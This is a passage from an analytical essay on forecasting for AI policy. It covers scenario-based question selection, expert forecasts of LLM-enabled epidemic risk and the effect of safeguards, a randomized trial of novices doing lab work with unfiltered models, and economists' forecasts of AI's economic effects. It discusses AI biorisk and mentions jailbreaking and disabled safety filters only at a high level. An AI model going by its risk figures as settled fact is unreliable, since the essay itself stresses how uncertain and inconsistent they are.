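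The conditional trees study took 24 interviews and a team of question writers, and few policymakers would know how to use the ratings it produced. Integrated Strategic Forecasting, a procedure that RAND and Metaculus published in 2026, makes choosing questions part of a planning process. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote it, also worked on conditional trees. The procedure involves project managers, subject-matter experts, forecasters and the stakeholders who will use the results.

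1. The team agrees with the stakeholders on the topic, the aims, the period to cover and what to leave out.
2. It writes scenarios, breaks them down into drivers, smaller drivers and signals, and keeps the questions with the highest value of information.
3. It arranges the questions on a "forecasting map", which shows the driver and signal that each belongs to and which questions come first.
4. As forecasts change, it adds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to the scenarios. A surprising result sends the team back to the assumptions behind them.
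5. It briefs policymakers on the revised scenarios, at a time that fits their planning cycle, and starts again.

Most teams will not collect conditional forecasts for every possible question, so they need an easier way to narrow the list. The method uses a grid from the British government's guide to futures work. Planners place each driver on the grid according to how important it is to the policy and how uncertain it is, then concentrate on the drivers that are both highly important and highly uncertain.

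This is a rough version of the formula. Importance corresponds to the gap between the forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", and uncertainty to how far the chance of a "yes" is from 0% or 100%. In the first example above, suppose the risk is still 13% after a "yes" and 3% after a "no", but the chance of a "yes" is 2% instead of 20%. The indicator's value falls from 6.8% of the maximum to 1.3%, even though the event would be just as alarming.

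Workshop participants use the grid to rate a driver, but forecasters answer one specific question about it. Participants may rate public opinion as important and uncertain, and so choose a question about next year's polls, even if nobody would change their view of the scenarios after seeing the results. Applying the formula would reveal this problem. A team could check its final ten or twenty questions this way by asking a few forecasters for the three numbers the formula requires.

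Metaculus has used AI software to generate an example map of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. An invented branch of such a map might have firms' trust in agents as a driver, with liability for mistakes as a smaller driver beneath it. A signal would be insurers refusing to cover the damage that agents do. The question could be whether any of the five largest American business insurers will exclude such damage from its standard policy before 2028. If forecasters put the chance at 50% and firms would be much slower to adopt agents after an exclusion, the question belongs near the top of the list.

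Software that drafts a map in minutes would remove the biggest drawback of conditional trees, which is the labour they require. But the experts in that study often said that the interview prompted ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had, and many of these ideas were missing from forecasting platforms. A map drafted without such interviews could easily repeat familiar subjects, so experts should at least have a chance to add branches.

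RAND illustrates the approach with an example from outside AI. It starts with the issue of how to position NATO forces in Poland and turns this into a strategic question about how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. It then breaks that into smaller questions, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. This smaller question is much easier to research, and a short rebuilding time would be an important warning.

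But the strategic question now leaves out the choice of where NATO puts its forces. The chance of an invasion depends partly on that choice, and a forecast of 5% already includes whatever the forecasters expect NATO to do. To compare options, a commander would need forecasts for at least two deployments, with all the difficulties of estimating a policy's effect. Sarma and colleagues raised this problem about forecasts in general, and breaking a question into smaller parts does not solve it.

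Integrated Strategic Forecasting describes its approach as exploratory. Parts of the approach have some support, since crowds have forecast many short-term events well and the superforecasters found screened questions more informative than popular ones. Neither finding shows that a team using all five steps would understand a problem better, or choose a better policy, than one that only wrote scenarios.

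Some evidence for a first test may already exist. RAND's archive of its closed forecasting platform lists 409 published questions and 3,433 forecasters, who made about 200,000 forecasts. It includes 298 scored questions, with their results and a record of how the crowd's forecasts changed over time. Researchers could pair early questions with later ones on the same subject and ask new forecasters, who don't know the results, which early answers should have changed the later forecasts most. If the crowd's later forecasts did move most after those answers, and in the right direction, that would be a reason to trust value-of-information estimates for questions that nobody can score for decades.

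## Forecasting safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

McCaslin and colleagues left comparing policies to later work, and the Forecasting Research Institute turned to policies in July 2025 with *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (protection against the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms) and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028. Participants answered first under existing conditions, then assuming that AI had gained certain abilities, and then assuming that safeguards were also in force.

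### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of them had doctorates. Participants considered thirteen abilities that large language models might show in tests in early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical laboratory problems.

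| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers would keep the parameters of the most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests that its developer wants it to refuse). Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

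On these medians, the AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk and the safeguards take away 0.85 of them:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.89.

The safeguards therefore remove about 89% of the added risk, or 68% of the total risk. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

The 89% combines three separate medians, so the typical expert need not believe it. Here are three invented experts:

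| | As things stand | With the AI ability | With safeguards too | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% | 50% |
| Bo | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 89% |
| Cat | 2% | 10% | 8% | 25% |

The medians of the first three columns match the study's, but the median expert here thinks safeguards remove only half of the added risk.

### What supports the safeguard forecast

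The 0.4% is the experts' judgment about how well a set of safeguards would work against an ability that AI didn't have when they answered. They knew a lot about laboratories and earlier attempts to control dangerous materials, but had no cases of these safeguards succeeding or failing under such conditions.

The forecasters also assumed that the measures were in force, so they didn't account for the chance that governments never adopt them. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that executive orders from Biden and Trump tied federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen DNA orders, and argues that screening should be required by law. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends requiring it for private orders too. The forecast applies only if governments act on advice like this. It also covers both kinds of safeguard together, so a government that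 could screen DNA orders but couldn't stop foreign companies from releasing open-weight models should expect a smaller reduction in risk.

Participants had to judge how well the measures would work once in force. Someone who pictured strict screening and models that nobody can jailbreak would forecast a much larger drop in risk than someone who expected people to get around both. A few may also have taken the new laws as a sign that something alarming had happened, which would introduce the selection bias described earlier.

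The probabilities are so small that slight changes matter. If the last median had been 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the share of added risk removed would have been 79%. The two capability forecasts are also odd. An AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus sounds much more dangerous than one that does well on a test, yet it received the lower median, 1.25% against 1.5%. Some experts may have thought that an AI with expert knowledge would also help trained biologists, who are already more dangerous. But it seems at least as likely that people can't reliably distinguish between risks this small.

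Observed outcomes won't soon show whether the safeguards work either. Suppose AI gains the ability and the safeguards are in force. The chance of a year without an epidemic is then 99.6% if the true annual risk is 0.4%, and 98.75% if the safeguards are useless and the risk is still 1.25%. One year without an epidemic would therefore be very weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 270 such years in a row for the evidence to favour 0.4% over 1.25% by ten to one.

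If an epidemic happened, people might disagree about whether humans caused it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* is a similar question on a public platform. Its rules allow for the possibility that findings on an outbreak's origin may be inconclusive, and they exclude anything investigators conclude about COVID-19.

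### How much forecasters disagree

The study's charts include 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These show how much a median might have moved with a different sample of experts. They get narrower as a panel grows, even if its members disagree just as much, so they don't measure how far apart individual answers were.

In a later survey by the same institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance of an accidental or deliberate human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles.

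A gap this wide can change the decision. Suppose everyone agreed that AI and safeguards multiply the risk in the proportions given by the 2025 medians. Safeguards would then prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if the starting risk is 0.3%, about 2,800 if it is 1%, and 14 if it is 0.005%. People who hold either of the first two estimates would probably accept expensive safeguards, while someone who holds the third might reasonably spend the money on something else.

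Other exercises give different estimates, partly because they ask about different outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament into yearly rates. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part. They gave an engineered pathogen a 0.18% chance a year of killing more than 1% of the world's population between 2023 and 2030, while superforecasters gave it 0.04%. One per cent of the population is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold in the 2025 study. If the experts in both exercises were right, about 60% of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million, which is hard to believe.

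In April 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd forecast of 5% that bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030, or roughly 1% a year. That question includes diseases of animals and crops. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were much more pessimistic, giving 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Even a yearly risk of 1.5% comes to only 7.3% over five years. But $100 billion in financial losses could count as a catastrophe in that survey, and this is much easier to imagine than an epidemic.

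### The case for asking anyway

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes conditional policy forecasts as a way to identify the most promising solutions to global problems. Luca Righetti, who also co-wrote the forecasting study, makes the fullest argument for quantifying this risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He points out that AI companies already test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. They then have to decide whether a result calls for more safeguards, but they can't tell from a test score alone how much more likely an epidemic has become. To estimate that increase, people have to state the assumptions that connect test scores to epidemic risk, so others can see which assumption they disagree about.

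Righetti uses a simple model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. He considers AI systems that enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza and that also help plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

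| | Yearly risk now (90% range) | Yearly risk with these AI systems (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of the reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti's central estimate implies 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. He says this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could compare the $100 billion with the cost of delaying a model or restricting who may use it. Righetti acknowledges that the estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment, and thinks governments and companies will have to make such decisions despite uncertainty that nobody can remove.

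This is a good argument for doing the exercise, since a company that releases a model without any estimate has still decided that the risk is acceptable. It gives less support for acting on the exact results, because Righetti's range for the risk with AI starts at 0.15%, his central estimate for the risk today. Righetti's model is more useful for showing what to investigate, because a reader who doubts the result can change one assumption and see how much difference it makes.

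### The virology test

Most participants in the study thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. Almost immediately afterwards, the institute worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics, to compare OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists, and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. These are further cases of forecasters underestimating AI's progress on tests, and AI's lead has since grown. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the virology test.

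TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago", which corresponds to a rise in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The arithmetic is consistent with the forecasts. If one person held both median views, they could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing the test by early 2026, because 0.20 × 1.5% already accounts for all of the 0.3%. On learning that AI had passed, they should have raised their forecast to 1.5%.

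Forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates that much. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, at least four months after the o3 result, and the median forecast was still 0.3% for a slightly broader outcome. They surveyed a different group, some of whom may not have heard about o3, but a fivefold rise in informed people's estimates should have been visible.

A likely explanation is that experts who imagined an AI passing the test also imagined that it could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one language model's results on the test, says the test measures relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. An AI could therefore pass without the practical ability that experts had in mind, in which case the 1.5% forecast was about a different kind of AI from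 the one that passed.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested the practical ability directly in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

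Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Superforecasters came closest in both columns, and biosecurity experts were in between. The gaps between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, though the same order appeared in more than 75% of Parry and colleagues' random resamples. Superforecasters were still too optimistic about the language models. If the true success rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%.

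For judging AI risk, the difference between the columns matters more than either column alone, and the virologists forecast it better. Their medians imply that language models would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial found no significant difference between participants with and without language models. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that language models made completing the three core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may have been lucky, and the range also includes the superforecasters' answer. But they seem to have overestimated how well beginners would do in general, rather than how much AI would help them.

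The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit from AI, and people with language models got further through the intermediate steps. But most beginners did not become competent laboratory workers, even with help from models that could beat experts on a test. Forecasters had expected AI to take much longer to do well on the virology test, and to help beginners much more than it did.

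### How the trial changed the risk forecasts

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six (40%) lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their risk estimates down slightly. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately.

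These changes are modest given how surprising the result was, but there were good reasons for caution. The trial used models from mid-2025, the forecast was for 2028, and beginners are one possible source of an outbreak among several. Answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group rather than responded to the evidence.

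Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk for several possible results of a 2026 repeat of the trial. The median was 0.3% if 5% of people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The last figure is very close to the 1.25% forecast in the 2025 study for a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two conditions are different, but most respondents thought that success in one would go with success in the other. This gives some reason to think that another panel would forecast a similar increase in risk, although the same institute ran both surveys. It doesn't show that the forecasts are right. The second survey provides no such support for the forecast that safeguards would reduce the risk to 0.4%.

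Respondents' median forecasts of the success rate were well below 50%, at 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If these forecasts are right, the situation in which safeguards would remove 0.85 points of yearly risk is some way off, and their immediate benefit is smaller. But respondents had just learned that they were too optimistic about AI in the laboratory, and may have overcorrected. Similar caution would have been a mistake on the virology test.

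Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety filters. A future trial could test part of the safeguard forecast by adding a third group whose models had the filters switched on. This would show how much the filters reduce success, and random assignment would prevent selection bias. The size of the trial would depend on how capable the models had become. Researchers would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 25% to 10%. At 2025 success rates, they would need nearly 600 per group to detect a fall from 5% to 2%.

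## Forecasting economic policies under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Economic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of how well safeguards prevent large epidemics. Governments regularly publish figures on output and employment, while large epidemics are too rare for anyone to check those forecasts soon. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work for AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts" below), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants spent an average of eight hours forecasting the US economy under three rates of AI progress, estimating the effects of six policies and saying which ones they supported.

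Only two of the 69 participants came from the survey's pool of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in any of the field's top five journals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account for general readers, nevertheless calls them "leading economists". About 3% of the experts who received invitations completed the survey. The researchers partly corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, mainly experienced economists and North Americans.

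### Three levels of AI ability

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI can match people on both cost and reliability, but it doesn't have to be in use. For example, a robot's ability to clean any kitchen would count even if regulators kept the robot out of people's homes.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
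|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a good PhD student; do half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14% | 13% | 18% |

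The percentages are averages, and individual economists differed a lot. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. When the LEAP panel answered the same question in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with a median of 10% in this survey. LEAP's panelists may have been more optimistic about AI, but they also answered later than many of the survey's participants.

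### Growth and work

Participants forecast inflation-adjusted growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. They also forecast labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The "overall" column gives economists' median forecasts when they took into account everything they believed about AI.

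| | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation at the start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation at the start of 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The overall growth forecast is higher than most official and private ones, which are around 2%. But even 3.5% growth would be slower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. Economists gave several reasons for expecting such a modest effect from machines that surpass people at most tasks. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and shortages of power and chips could limit AI. An ageing population and trade wars could also offset some of the gains. AI experts were more optimistic, expecting 5.3% growth by the late 2040s in the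 rapid scenario.

The median forecast of 55% in the table for labour force participation in 2050 combines two different views. The 15 economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress had a median forecast of 46.6%, while the other 44 had a median of 58%. A government would probably do better to prepare for both futures, one with fast growth and less than half of adults in the labour force and one not very different from today, than to plan for 55%.

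Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They multiply the 4.2-point gap in labor force participation between slow and rapid progress by 270 million people, which gives about 11 million, and round down. They acknowledge that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, so the gap isn't purely an effect of AI. The gap would also include people who stopped working because they had become rich enough to.

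The estimate also depends on the weights. The most heavily weighted economist counts 13 times as much as the least. Without weights, the median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress would be 58% instead of 55%, a fall of four points from today's 62% rather than seven. The weighting is reasonable, but an estimate that changes this much without it should not be quoted as what economists in general expect.

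### When the medians don't add up

As with Metaculus' conditional pairs, the scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely each scenario is, should average out to the overall forecast. Economists' forecasts of GDP growth up to 2030 pass this test:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47, compared with 2.5% overall.

Their forecasts for the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour of work, do not. The medians for 2030 were 2.0% a year under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate and 3.2% under rapid:

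0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.5 + 0.140 × 3.2 = 2.41, compared with 2.0% overall.

This can happen even if every economist is consistent. For example, three hypothetical economists all give the scenarios probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Eli | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Fay | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
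| Median | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Each person's overall forecast is the correct weighted average of their forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress. But the weighted average of the medians is 2.4%, because the median forecast is Eli's for slow progress and Dina's for moderate and rapid progress.

Some of the real economists may have been inconsistent, however, and the survey's checks would have missed it. One check compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted average of their scenario forecasts, but flagged only gaps of more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2% overall would have passed unless their scenarios averaged more than 12% or less than −8%. The researchers removed answers only when the overall forecast lay outside the range of the person's three scenario forecasts. An economist who gave the medians above, with 2.0% overall, would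 have passed both checks.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently. That could explain the gap, since productivity had recently grown by 1.94% a year. An economist could have answered the overall question from past data and thought about AI only when the next question described it.

The overall forecast is the same as the slow one, so a budget office that read only the overall figure would conclude that AI was not expected to raise productivity growth. But the scenario forecasts imply an extra 0.4 percentage points a year. After five years, that would add about 2% to output per hour, or around $600 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy if people worked the same hours. The researchers could publish the median of participants' own weighted averages next to the median overall forecast. If the two were close,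 the gap between the overall and scenario forecasts would be a harmless result of using medians.

### Six policies

Participants next estimated how each of six policies would change growth and participation, compared with adopting none of them. To estimate each policy's effect directly, they considered one policy at a time and ignored the political circumstances that might lead to it. A value-added tax (VAT), a tax on what people buy, pays for three of the policies.

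- **Retraining support.** Workers who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation get up to $25,000 a year for training, for up to two years, with career advice and help with moving. A payroll tax of 0.5% pays for it.
- **Better unemployment insurance.** Workers who lose jobs in those industries get 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months. If they take a lower-paid job, they get half the difference for up to two years. Employers pay through higher payroll taxes.
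- **Universal basic income.** Every adult citizen gets $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% VAT.
- **A "Manhattan Project" for AI.** The federal government spends 0.4% of GDP a year, about $120 billion, on improving AI, and makes it easier to get permits for data centres and power plants. A 0.7% VAT pays for it.
- **Compute tax.** Organisations that use a lot of electricity for AI pay $50 for each megawatt-hour above a threshold, and consumers receive the money.
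- **Job guarantee.** Any adult who wants a job can have one at $15 an hour or more with benefits, funded by a 0.5% VAT.

The table shows economists' median estimates for 2030 in percentage points, first overall and then under rapid AI progress. The last column gives their median probability that the United States would adopt the policy, or a similar one, by the end of 2026.

| Policy | Effect on yearly growth | Effect on participation | Support | Oppose | Chance of adoption |
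|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1.0 | 71.8% | 19.9% | 10% |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 17.6% | 10% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Universal basic income | 0 / 0 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 37.4% | 38.2% | 0.4% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 45.9% | 6.6% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1.0 / +2.0 | 13.7% | 56.8% | 0.8% |

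No policy goes from helpful to harmful under rapid progress, but the expected effect of retraining and the job guarantee on participation doubles. One percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The increase for retraining is a little surprising, because several economists warned in their comments that AI might advance faster than people could retrain. They may have thought that a programme could miss many workers and still reach more of them when more were losing their jobs.

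The published policy effects are medians without ranges, so readers can't tell how far apart the estimates were. A median of zero could mean that economists agreed a policy would do nothing, or that about as many expected large gains as large losses. The comments on unemployment insurance suggest at least some disagreement of this kind, since some economists thought benefits would keep people looking for work, while others thought people would look less hard.

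The policies' predicted effects on growth are also small compared with how much the forecasts vary with the question asked. In the main part of the survey, economists' median forecast under rapid progress was growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030. In the policy part, their median for the same period and scenario, with none of the six policies in place, was 3.0%. This gap of 0.3 points is as large as the biggest effect they predicted for any policy. The policies can't explain the gap, since economists thought each was unlikely to pass and would have expected them to add little to growth. The two medians come from slightly different sets of economists, which may explain some of it. Estimates of a policy's effect could still be more reliable than the gap suggests, because an economist's errors about overall growth cancel out when they compare their own forecasts with and without the policy.

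The tax proposed for the job guarantee may also be too small to fund it. If a 0.7% VAT raises $120 billion, a 0.5% VAT should raise about $86 billion. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs about $31,000 a year in wages, so the tax would pay for roughly 2.76 million jobs. That is just enough for the one-point rise in participation that economists expected overall, with nothing left for benefits, materials or people who were already unemployed and looking for work. A two-point rise would cost at least twice as much. Some economists may have assumed the government would borrow the rest, and others that it would limit the number of jobs. If so, they were estimating the effects of different policies.

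### When predicted effects don't explain support

For some policies, economists' support fits their forecasts. They favoured retraining, which they expected to raise both growth and labour force participation. Many of those who opposed a basic income said it would discourage people from working.

But they predicted no effect on growth or participation from either unemployment insurance or the compute tax, and support for the first was twice as high. They also expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, at no cost to growth, and supported it least. The other groups' opinions don't follow from their forecasts either:

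| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

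Under rapid progress, economists and the public both expected a job guarantee to raise labour force participation by two percentage points and add almost nothing to growth, but the public was four times as likely as economists to support it. AI experts expected an AI Manhattan Project to add 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, more than economists expected, but a far smaller share of AI experts supported it. Karger and colleagues suggest that AI experts may worry that government-directed research would crowd out better work by companies.

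Part of this must come from values. Two people can agree that a basic income would lower labor force participation by two percentage points and disagree about whether that is bad, since some of the people who stopped working would be caring for children or studying. But much of it could come from effects the survey left out. One economist called the job guarantee "expensive make-work", which is a prediction about what the jobs would produce. Others supported unemployment insurance because they thought it would keep society stable.

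Survey participants forecast household income, inequality and life satisfaction under each rate of AI progress, but weren't asked how the six policies would change them. That omission is odd for a basic income, whose main purpose is to give people money. If economists and the public had also agreed about its effects on poverty, their remaining disagreement would be much more likely to be about values. Without those forecasts, a minister can't tell whether better evidence would change anyone's mind.

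Participants also had to say whether they supported each policy without being told which AI scenario to assume. "Support" meant accepting the policy with at most minor changes. Someone who wanted a basic income only if AI took most jobs would have had to choose between "yes", "no" and "unsure", and 24% of economists were unsure. Some wrote that a basic income would become inevitable under rapid progress. Asking about support in each scenario would have shown which policies governments should adopt now and which they should prepare in case they are needed.

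### How much the scenarios explain

Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about the economy. They used each person's low, middle and high forecasts to estimate how likely that person thought different growth rates were. They then combined these estimates across economists and split the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible results are, into four parts. For growth up to 2030, the shares were:

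| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios account for 5.1% of all the variation, including each person's own uncertainty. The 5.1% is the sum of the last two rows before rounding. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4%, and nearly all of that is about what would happen to growth within a scenario.

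The 5.1% can be roughly reproduced from the medians. The survey asked for low and high forecasts only overall and under rapid progress, so the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Growth averages about 2.33% in the combined scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, which has a 14% chance. The variance between them is

0.14 × 0.86 × (3.3 − 2.33)² = 0.113.

The total variance is 1.494², or 2.23, and 0.113 is 5.1% of that. Treating slow and moderate as separate scenarios raises the share to about 8.5%, which is still small. The low probability economists gave to rapid progress only partly explains this. If the rapid scenario had a 50% chance and nothing else changed, the gap between it and the combined slow and moderate scenario would account for about 7.5% of the variance.

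This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Other results in the survey also count against his view. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected overall growth of 2.6% a year up to 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest. The LEAP economists gave rapid progress twice the probability, yet their median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

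Two participants may have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. One might have imagined excellent software and clumsy robots, while the other imagined robots in every factory. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. The researchers think this effect was small, because participants' comments suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

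The problem is probably more serious for 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 could expect very different AI in 2045. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for nearly 40% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050, and some of that disagreement is probably about AI progress after 2030. The evidence against Cunningham is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the longer term.

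For people who use scenarios to plan economic policy, the main lesson is that the speed of AI progress is a poor guide to how the economy will do. Learning that AI progress had been rapid would make economists less certain about growth. The standard deviation of their combined forecast, roughly the size of a typical miss, would rise from 1.5 points to 2.0. A planner who imagined a single economy for each scenario would miss most of the range. Planners might do better to build scenarios around how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether displaced workers find new jobs, which were among the things economists disagreed about. They would then track figures such as the share of work done with AI and the number of people leaving the labour force, rather than scores on AI tests.

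AI progress could still matter a great deal for particular decisions. Economists' combined forecast gives about a 14% chance that labour force participation will be below 45% in 2050 under rapid progress, which would mean tens of millions fewer people in the labour force. Unemployment benefits funded by taxes on wages would then be very hard to sustain. A treasury might want a plan for that outcome even though it is unlikely and the scenarios explain so little of the variation in growth.

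## Language models in place of human participants

The 2023 AI Pathways workshop collected only five or six answers to a typical question over two days. A language model can answer thousands of questions in that time, so some researchers now have models write scenarios, judge policies or make forecasts. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used models to search for policies against harms from AI-generated media. They present the method as a cheap first step that could point policymakers to options worth testing properly.

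### Putting a policy into a story

The researchers studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. For each harm they used three stories of about 340 words, which GPT-4 had written in 2024 and set in the United States about five years later. In one story about manipulation, a journalist notices a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight. A labourer sees the same article in his personalised news feed and considers trying the pesticide.

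In an earlier study, members of the public had read these stories and suggested remedies, each naming who should act and how. They came up with 31 measures against manipulation, such as teaching digital literacy in schools. The simulation tests a combination of measures in three steps:

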